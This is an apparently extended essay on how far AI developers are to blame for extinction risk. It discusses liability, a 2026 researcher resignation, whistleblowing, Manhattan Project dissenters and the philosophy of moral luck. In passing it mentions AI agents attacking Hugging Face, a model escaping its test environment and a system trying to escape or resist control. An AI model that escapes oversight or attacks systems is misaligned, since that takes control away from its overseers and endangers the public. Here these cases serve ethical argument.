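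Many American states have limited this rule, so that some defendants pay only in proportion to their fault. Courts have also found ways to divide the cost when nobody can tell who caused a particular injury. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several manufacturers of a drug that her mother had taken in pregnancy and that she blamed for her illness. Each manufacturer could be liable in proportion to its market share. A similar rule could apply if an AI system injured people and nobody could establish which developer's model caused the harm.

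Liability is much less useful against extinction, since people normally can't sue until they have been injured. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If a cold costs the neighbour $300, the spraying has an expected cost to him of $30, even before anyone knows whether he will fall ill. A government could likewise charge AI developers in advance for the risk they create, or make them buy insurance. But it would first have to decide how large the risk is, and a charge based on D's estimate of 15% would be 150 times as high as one based on A's 0.1%.

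## Staying, leaving and speaking out

No lawsuit could undo an extinction, so C and D have to decide beforehand whether to stay in their jobs, leave or speak out. A, who looked carefully and found little danger, has no obvious reason to resign. B needs to investigate the danger before deciding.

People who think their work endangers others have at least two duties to them: to stop adding to the danger unless something justifies it, and not to let them believe that all is well. A builder can fulfil one duty without the other, by resigning without warning anyone or by speaking openly about the danger while continuing the work.

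### Why Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, images and code, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so he left with none, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

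Coxon had moved to Anthropic because it was known for safety. He found its safety work earnest, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. He concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms humans in a range of tasks unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together.

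His complaint was therefore about the race itself, and he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. According to the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private.

Before resigning, Jacob Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered a safety job. He decided against the job because, as he put it in Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". That feeling is not reliable evidence of complicity, because a safety researcher who persuades a company to delay a dangerous launch is working against the race.

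Coxon made a better argument in his posts, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that anyone who accepts the race and tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that no better course is available. He thought there was one, because recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. This directly challenges C's reason for staying, which depends on the race continuing whatever C does.

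Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. That is a little unfair to Coxon, who suggested an agreement between American companies. To prevent a global race, he also suggested steps that would require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. But he said little about how to get China to agree.

Coxon gave up shares in a company that was about to be worth more than a trillion dollars, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not evidence that he was right about the danger. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so the sacrifice was smaller than it might have been.

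Fortune counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post within two days, and within a week the heads of several rival companies had agreed that AI development should slow down. Coxon does not deserve all the credit, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a slowdown two days before Coxon resigned, and the summer's hacking incidents had already alarmed many people. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings over the years and changed much less. Someone thinking of resigning should expect a result closer to theirs.

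### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, replied the next day that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. He also admitted that the company, which had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

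Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a post in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. Marks said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

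These statements are harder to dismiss than Coxon's alone. People can easily write off a former employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger and Marks had strong financial reasons to reassure the public. Their posts also show that a builder does not always have to resign to warn the public.

The Next Web describes Coxon and Hubinger as responding differently to the same trap, in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop it alone. This seems right, so neither man has to be acting in bad faith. They agree about the danger but disagree about whether someone in Hubinger's job can reduce it. But Hubinger could no longer claim ignorance if the company launched a superintelligence without a plan for aligning it.

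Coxon also wrote that some executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable but admit their fears in private. If that is true, they are misleading the people they put at risk, which is wrong whether or not they are right to stay.

### What a worried builder can do from inside

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is a detailed guide to this choice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. It drew on three surveys of people the nonprofit considers experts, and its recommendation is "it's complicated". The nonprofit discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This is a reason to read the guide's case for joining with some care, though much of the guide is a warning.

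One argument for staying is that safety researchers at a frontier developer can use stronger models, more computing power and information that outsiders lack. They also work alongside the people who would have to adopt their methods. In some of these jobs, a good researcher who leaves may be hard to replace.

Insiders may also influence their company and, through it, the rest of the industry. Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in 2023, which set out the safety measures it would require as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar policies within about a year. But such gains can be temporary. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy. 80,000 Hours says the hope of changing a company's culture should not be a big reason to join.

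Employees can also see evidence of danger before anyone else does. This is a good reason to have honest people inside, but only if they are able and willing to tell someone who can act on it.

80,000 Hours thinks the main effect of most jobs at AI companies, including sales, marketing and recruitment as well as research, is to make the company more successful and bring transformative AI closer. It also rejects the excuse that another applicant would do the same work. A job offer is some evidence that a person would do the job better than the next applicant, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm.

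Safety staff can do harm by making their employer look trustworthy. Anthropic has emphasized responsible development when seeking investment, so C's presence may help it raise money for larger models. Carlsmith worried that people would take his own move there as a sign that the company is trustworthy.

The job may also change what people believe. Companies tend to attract employees who already approve of their decisions, and high pay can keep people there after they think they should leave. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends whose incomes do not depend on the company, save enough money to quit, and notice if their role changes. It has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to apply for other roles.

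Critics in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways to do good, think this advice is still too friendly to the companies. Some wanted the nonprofit to remove OpenAI from its job board because they thought the company had behaved recklessly and should not get free help recruiting. They also argued that newcomers to the field could not tell a real safety job from one that exists mainly for show. The nonprofit replied that listing a job does not mean endorsing the employer, and narrowed its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work.

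In August 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. The critics have a point about such labels, because a person in a policy job might draft a strong safety law or lobby against one. An applicant has to find out which the job involves.

### Is safety work morally different?

Safety work and capabilities work have different aims, and a person's aim is some evidence of their attitude to others. That is one reason to think better of C than of D. But a good aim does not guarantee a good effect, and the two kinds of work are hard to separate.

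The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. Researchers developed it to help align AI, and it made models easier to control. It also made them much more useful, which attracted customers and investment and arguably sped up the field.

Whether such work helps depends on how much safer it makes a system and how much sooner the system arrives. Suppose a safety team lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, and each additional year before launch would allow the whole field to lower it by 1.5 points. The team then does more good than harm only if its work brings the launch forward by less than 2.4 months. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why C's job title doesn't settle whether the work helps.

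Capabilities jobs also differ in how much they speed up the arrival of transformative AI. 80,000 Hours reports that training larger models on more data probably does the most, while building applications on existing models does less. Coxon's work was therefore of the kind most likely to speed it up. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Wall Street Journal that "Jacob is building the brain" and that somebody else then trains it to behave.

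Safety work is part of developing a product that a company can sell. A team that trains a powerful model to give polite answers may help the company release a system it does not understand. A team that looks for hidden dangers and can block a release has a much stronger claim to be lowering the risk. Security staff also have a fairly strong case, since preventing the theft of a powerful model is useful even if its developer is irresponsible.

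Some people think nobody should do work that speeds up AI until there is a plan to make it safe. 80,000 Hours accepts this as a rule of thumb for work whose main effect is to speed things up, but allows exceptions, possibly including work that helps an unusually careful company stay ahead of careless ones. The nonprofit also considers the argument that slower research now could lead to faster progress later, because computing power would keep growing and researchers could suddenly put it to use. Both arguments could be correct, but they can justify almost any job advancing AI capabilities, so a builder who relies on them should be able to explain what evidence would count against them.

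### What the atomic scientists did

Coxon said it was "kind of insane" that engineers were doing this work on their MacBooks in San Francisco instead of in a desert bunker, as in the Manhattan Project. That project's scientists faced a similar choice about whether to stay, and government control did not make it easy for them to be heard.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave Los Alamos. The authorities let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

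Rotblat stopped contributing to a weapon he no longer thought justified, but his departure did not delay it. He could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure did not prompt them to reconsider either. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which he helped to found and where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to control nuclear weapons. He and the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

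James Franck, a German physicist who had left his country after the Nazis took power, chose to argue from inside the project. When he joined its laboratory in Chicago, he insisted on a chance to tell someone at the highest level of government his views on using the bomb. In June 1945 a committee he chaired urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. It warned that a surprise attack would destroy trust and start an arms race. Four senior scientists advising the government, including Oppenheimer and Compton, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

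Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped to start the American project by drafting a letter to President Roosevelt with Albert Einstein. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. Army officials held on to the petition, and Truman apparently never saw it. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that month, only 15% wanted the military to use the weapon in whatever way was most effective.

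Most scientists stayed and signed nothing. Rotblat later wrote that many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The dissenters did not prevent the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But after the war, many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. Politicians listened to them partly because they had built the bomb. This gives some support to the argument for staying to gain influence later, though Rotblat's career shows that people who leave can gain it too.

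It is hard to draw firmer lessons for AI. The atomic scientists worked in secret for a government at war and could have gone to prison for publishing what they knew, whereas Coxon could explain his reasons publicly on the day he resigned. The scientists also knew that the bomb was meant to kill people, while the danger from AI is disputed and its builders would not intend the harm. Almost nobody followed Rotblat, so we cannot learn from his case what would have happened if half the physicists had left with him.

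### Speaking out together

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, and the others included Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Neel Nanda. The group asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, to set up anonymous ways to report concerns to boards and regulators, and to support open criticism. It also asked companies not to punish employees who go public with confidential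 information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal conduct, which many of the dangers they feared did not involve.

By July 2026 the subject was much less taboo. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Nolan put the number at more than 1,300 by September. The signatories called for tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they said that society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks, but intense competitive pressure discouraged companies from slowing down alone. Amodei, Pachocki, Coxon and Meta AI's chief scientist all signed.

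The people who signed the 2024 letter were criticizing powerful employers, and some had a lot to lose. In 2026 many employees were agreeing with their own bosses, which took less courage, but the bosses' support made the statement harder for governments to ignore. Signing it did not commit anyone to stop work, so D could have signed it and gone on to train a larger model.

Employees have more power than they use when they make a statement of this kind. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew it. Both cases show that a company may give way to a large group of employees even when it could easily replace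 any one of them, though neither case was about slowing AI.

Worried employees could use that power by promising to stop certain work if, say, half of their colleagues made the same promise. Nobody would then have to give up a job for a gesture that changed nothing. If the promise covered several companies, it would also address the worry that a rival would take over the work. Such a promise would be hard to organize, particularly across borders, but people who say they would stop if others did could at least find out how many others feel the same way.

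### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few American laws written partly for employees of frontier developers. It forbids these companies from punishing certain employees for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally and send monthly updates to whoever made the report.

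The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It applies to reports to officials and managers, not posts on social media. It is also more useful to someone who has found a particular danger than to someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal.

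A builder with a general fear can still speak to elected officials. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Julie Menin, speaker of New York's city council, invited Coxon to testify in October 2026 alongside representatives of the AI companies. She also urged other AI whistleblowers to testify as the council considered new safety bills.

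Weak legal protection makes silence easier to excuse, but does not always excuse it. An employee who knows that a model has escaped its test environment, and that managers are hiding it, should tell the authorities even if doing so sets back their career. An employee who is only vaguely uneasy has less to report and can reasonably raise the concern with colleagues first. Nobody should publish details that would help others build a weapon or steal a model, because the warning could then cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

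### When staying is defensible

A builder who puts the risk as high as C does can defend staying only if the job probably makes catastrophe less likely. C has to count against the job any speeding up of AI and any unearned trust the company gains, and compare it with the best alternative. There are now many alternatives. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Others work for government institutes, universities and think tanks.

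C should also decide in advance what would be a reason to leave, and tell somebody outside the company. Franck similarly set a condition for joining the bomb project. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of the commitment it later abandoned should have reconsidered working there in February 2026, even if they then decided to stay.

Someone who stays to have influence has to use it. A fair test is whether they can name a decision that went differently because they were there. If they cannot after two years, they should stop giving influence as their reason for staying. They must also be free to describe the danger honestly. If a company requires C to reassure the public about a risk that C privately puts at 15%, C should refuse, and resign if the company still insists.

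D does not meet the first of these conditions. D could ask for a transfer to work that reduces the danger, or find a job elsewhere. Some people in D's position have good reason to take time and plan a departure carefully. An engineer on a skilled-worker visa in the United States may have only 60 days to find a new employer after leaving, and others have relatives who depend on their salary. But these reasons become less convincing with every year that a highly paid engineer stays.

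### Responsibility for work already done

A builder who leaves stops adding to the danger but does not undo their earlier contribution to it. The companies still have the models Coxon helped to train and whatever his colleagues learned from him.

How far he is to blame for that work depends on what he believed when he did it. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had worried about superintelligence while at OpenAI, but had assumed that governments would coordinate to slow things down if necessary. A friend had tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it might be dangerous, but he stayed. His assumption partly excuses him, but he had been warned, and the excuse became weaker as the models improved and governments did little. Resigning does not change this, though it is a good reason to think better of him now.

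People who stop building AI also keep some duty to help. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered that the Citicorp tower in New York, completed the year before, might collapse in a severe storm. He told the owners, and welders strengthened its joints at night. He was right to keep taking responsibility for the building after it was finished, although the public did not learn of the danger until 1995. AI researchers who leave usually cannot repair the systems they worked on, but they can explain the risks to legislators, help outside researchers know what to test for, and warn people who are thinking of taking their old jobs.

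They may also have to decide what to do with the money they made. In November 2026 Coxon called his OpenAI shares "blood money" at an event at Stanford University, but said he was keeping them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). That is a better use for the profits of work he now considers reckless. But until he sells the shares, the value of his gift will rise and fall with OpenAI's, so the organizations he chooses will have a financial interest in the success of a company he wants to slow down.

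## Whether the outcome changes the blame

Jacob Coxon no longer controls what becomes of the models he helped to train. They may lead to cures for diseases or to a catastrophe, but his three years of work will be the same either way. It seems unfair to blame him more if things turn out badly. Yet people regularly judge taking a risk more harshly when it ends in harm, and philosophers disagree about whether they should.

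### Two drivers

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) described a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and cannot stop in time when a child runs into the road. The child dies, and the driver will blame himself for the death. If no child had appeared, he would have blamed himself only slightly, for the negligence, but he had no control over whether one did. Nagel called it moral luck when we judge people partly by things they do not control.

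But most of us also find it plausible that people should be judged only for what they can control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls this the Control Principle. If it is true, two equally careless drivers deserve the same blame, even if a child runs out in front of only one of them.

Nagel thought the outcome could even determine whether an act is justified or blameworthy. Someone who starts a violent revolution against a tyrant will be justified if it succeeds, and responsible for much pointless suffering if it fails. AI builders might hope that a good outcome will justify them in the same way. But Nagel made an exception for acts that are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". D's choice to accept a 15% chance of killing everyone in return for a salary is a good candidate for this exception.

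### Gauguin's gamble

Nagel was replying to an essay by Bernard Williams (available on the website Information Philosopher). Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons people who depend on him to paint in Tahiti. The painter cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argued that only success could justify his choice. He rejected a rule letting people abandon their families if they were convinced of their own genius, because it would reward self-delusion, and he thought it absurd to require the painter to consult professors of art first.

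Only some failures would prove Gauguin wrong. If an injury on the journey stopped him from painting again, his choice would have been for nothing, but he would never know whether it was a mistake. If he reached Tahiti and painted badly, he would know that it was. Similarly, a war that destroyed C's laboratory before C finished a safety project would not show that C was wrong to take the job. C would have been wrong if the project succeeded but mainly helped the company sell more dangerous models.

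Gauguin's example supports builders less than it seems to. Williams thought the people Gauguin had wronged could reject his justification even if he succeeded. Williams also mentioned a trustee for infants, who may not gamble with their money even if they would receive all the winnings. Winning does not remove the objection. Likewise, people who never agreed to the risk from AI could still object to it after AI had cured their illnesses.

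Nagel doubted that Gauguin's case showed moral luck. If success does not let Gauguin justify his choice to others, any gladness he feels about it need not be a moral judgment. Similarly, an AI builder's relief after a safe launch would not show that launching was right.

### The case for equal blame

Michael Zimmerman thinks luck affects how many things a person is responsible for but not how blameworthy they are. If two drivers are equally careless and only one hits and kills a child, only that driver is responsible for a death, but both are equally to blame. Suppose two chief executives each launch a system that they think has a 15% chance of killing a million people. One system kills them and the other works perfectly. On Zimmerman's view, only the first executive is responsible for a million deaths, but the second is just as blameworthy.

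David Enoch supports equal blame with the example of a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot of a tied game. We can judge how sensible the choice was from what the coach knew, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we can judge moral choices the same way, and that we have a practical reason to do so, because how well someone chose predicts their future choices better than one result does. An executive who took a 15% risk may well take another, even if the first did no harm.

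Matt Talbert argues for the same conclusion with a case in which two assassins shoot the same victim. Theories of causation differ on whether each assassin contributes more to the death when both bullets are needed or when either would have been enough. But we don't seem to need a theory of causation to decide how blameworthy they are. Talbert argues that if the size of their contribution doesn't affect their blameworthiness, the death doesn't either. This is another reason not to treat Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which depends on what other contributors do, as a measure of guilt.

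Zimmerman takes his view much further. Suppose someone with D's beliefs and motives would have taken D's job, but did not get the offer because of a clerical error and sold insurance instead. Zimmerman would say that this person is as blameworthy as D despite never having worked on AI, which is hard to believe. The encyclopedia describes a similar objection by Nathan Hanna, about a woman named Jenny who lives in a peaceful utopia but would have collaborated with the Nazis if she had lived under them. She seems less culpable than someone who did collaborate. We can reject this part of Zimmerman's view and still blame the two drivers equally, because both actually drove with neglected brakes.

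### The case for counting results

Michael Moore argues that we resent people more when they cause harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves, because those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. He also denies that results are usually a matter of luck in the ordinary sense. A gunman who hits his target is not lucky just because no hurricane blew the bullet off course. If a builder launches a system they expect to be dangerous and it kills people, it would be odd for them to complain of bad luck.

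Michael Otsuka defends a more limited kind of moral luck. He thinks people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided blame altogether. But he also thinks someone who freely takes a reckless gamble is more to blame if it ends badly. If a speeding driver kills a dog, the dog's owner can reasonably resent the driver more than if the dog had escaped. On this view, D could deserve more blame after a disaster than after a success, while A would deserve none in either case if A's inquiry was careful enough.

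Zimmerman could answer that the dog's owner has more to resent, but that the driver is no worse a person. This answer is more convincing, because the driver showed the same disregard for others before anyone knew where the dog would run. Otsuka and Zimmerman can agree that D is to blame even if nobody is hurt, but they disagree about whether a disaster would make D more blameworthy.

### How people judge once they know the result

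Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people believe in moral luck. *No luck for moral luck*, by Kneer and Machery, reports an experiment in which 196 people each read one of two versions of a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a bath for five minutes. The boy drowns in one version and is unharmed in the other. People who read about the death rated the mother 0.39 standard deviations more blameworthy and the punishment she deserved 0.79 standard deviations higher.

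The difference mostly disappeared when another 95 people read both versions. Of these, 87% rated the two mothers equally blameworthy, though only 64% thought they deserved equal punishment. So most people seem to agree with Zimmerman about blame when they can compare the cases.

A third experiment, with 566 people, suggests why those who read only one version disagreed. People who knew that the boy had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, while those who knew he was safe put it at 47%. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. It makes the mother seem more negligent because the danger seems more obvious.

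In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń looked for ways to correct this bias in ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a farmer spent money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood barriers. When a flood killed a worker and his two children, people rated her 0.70 standard deviations more blameworthy, and 1.18 standard deviations more deserving of punishment, than when the river stayed low. In another version, where an expert witness put the chance of a flood at 5%, the outcome had no significant effect on how negligent she seemed, and its effects on blame and punishment fell by about half.

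Other studies differ on how much results affect blame. The psychologist Fiery Cushman found a strong effect, whereas *They should have known better* found only a slight one, which arose mostly because people inferred negligence from the harm. Kneer and Skoczeń think the wording may matter, since Cushman asked about "blame" and several later studies asked whether people were "blameworthy".

Results can also bias people who think they should ignore them. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, asked 692 people to judge a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The participants rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations worse if the operation failed. Even those who said the outcome should not count rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations worse.

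Most of these experiments used short stories and volunteers recruited online, so the bias could be stronger or weaker after a real AI disaster. But the results suggest that many people would then think the danger had been obvious and A must have been negligent. Expert testimony might help less than it did in the flood story, because one expert could put the original risk at 0.1% and another at 15%.

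Builders can reduce this problem by recording their estimates and reasons before a launch. Such a record would help A show that the estimate was careful, and would stop D from claiming afterwards that nobody had expected any danger.

A good result can mislead people too. Dillon and Tinsley argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that organizations find it hard to learn from near misses, in which only chance prevented a failure. In later research with Matthew Cronin, quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), they found that people took more risks if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Before *Challenger* exploded, NASA had seen damaged seals on several shuttle flights that returned safely. An AI company whose model nearly escaped could make the same mistake by concluding that its safeguards had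 worked.

### What a safe launch would prove

One safe launch would hardly help to settle whether A or C is right about the risk of extinction. If we start out thinking that 0.1% and 15% are equally likely to be correct, survival lowers the probability of the 15% hypothesis from 50% only to

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 46%

One safe launch lowers our overall estimate of the risk from another like it from about 7.6% to 7.0%. If every launch carried the same risk, it would take 19 safe launches in a row to reduce the probability that the risk is 15% to less than 5%. But if the risk were 15%, humanity would have less than a 5% chance of surviving all 19.

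Evidence about how the system worked could be much more informative than the outcome. Researchers might discover that it never had any tendency to resist control, or that it tried to escape and failed because of a software fault. Everyone survived in both cases, but the first discovery would support A's estimate and the second would support C's, and neither would excuse D.

### Judging builders in advance

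If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame its builders. People who blame builders only after a disaster would therefore never blame anyone for causing extinction, though they might be furious with a builder whose system killed a hundred people. Anyone who looks back on a gamble with extinction will have survived it, so the builder will always look like a negligent driver who happened not to hit a child.

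We therefore have to judge builders by the risks they take, before we know the results. Nagel's view allows this, because he thought people could say in advance how their verdict would depend on the outcome. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing back upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have only been careless if it has not. Similarly, we can already say that if the technology kills everyone, D will have helped to kill them for a salary.

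Many American states also punish people who recklessly endanger others, even if nobody is hurt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Model Penal Code prescribes the same punishment for some attempted crimes as for completed ones. Whatever legal penalties AI builders should face, moral criticism of them can be justified before anyone is harmed.

### After a disaster that people survive

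After a smaller disaster, there would still be people alive to blame the builders and receive their apologies. Suppose an AI system shuts down a power grid and 200 people die. In another of Kneer and Machery's stories, a toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the supplier has fixed them and does not test the paint, and three children die. B is much like this toymaker, because B also had reason to check and did not. A is more like a toymaker who tested the paint carefully but missed the lead, and D is like one who thought the paint might well contain lead and sold the toys anyway.

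When B and D apologize, they should admit what they did wrong as well as express regret for the deaths, because the victims' families are owed an honest account of whether anyone ignored the danger. C should explain why C thought the work would make AI safer, and whether the disaster shows that C was wrong. All four should help investigators, and their company should pay for the harm even if no individual was at fault.

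They also have to reconsider their estimates. A failure that A had thought almost impossible would be evidence against A's understanding of these systems. If A kept working with the same 0.1% estimate without investigating, A would have a much weaker excuse the next time.

### What a blameless builder still owes

If A's mistake was innocent, A is blameless even if the work was wrong. It would still be strange for A to react to the deaths like someone who had read about them in a newspaper. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. Other people will rightly try to console the driver by telling him he was not to blame, but they will have some doubts about him if he accepts this too easily.

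Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, calls agent-regret "peculiar" because it is something like self-reproach in a person who did nothing wrong. Williams admitted that people could take it too far and punish themselves, but thought it would be a kind of insanity never to feel it. A developer can recognize that their work killed people without concluding that they deserved blame.

Williams suggested a way to tell whether someone feels agent-regret or merely accepts that they should bear a cost. If their unease would go away once an insurer had compensated the victim, they see the harm only as a cost that somebody had to pay. That is a sensible attitude to a broken window, but few drivers would feel that way about a child they had killed. Likewise, A should not feel that the matter is closed once the company's insurer has paid the families of the 200 people who died.

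A could offer to meet the families and answer their questions. A could also publish the mistake in the original argument so other builders do not repeat it, and give some of the money earned from the work to people it harmed. Williams thought the wish to make amends might lead a person to help someone else when nothing can be done for the victims.

Susan Wolf thinks that people who accept responsibility for harm beyond their own fault show a virtue that has no name. She compares it to generosity, which also means giving more than justice requires. Critics reply that if we expect more from the driver who killed a child than from one who did not, we already think he is more to blame. But we can expect a blameless driver to visit the child's parents, just as we can expect a customer who slips and breaks a vase to help pay for it.

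After a launch that harmed nobody, A might also discover a near miss. A would have no victims to compensate, but should still tell the public how close the system came to killing people, because the next system may soon expose them to the same risk.
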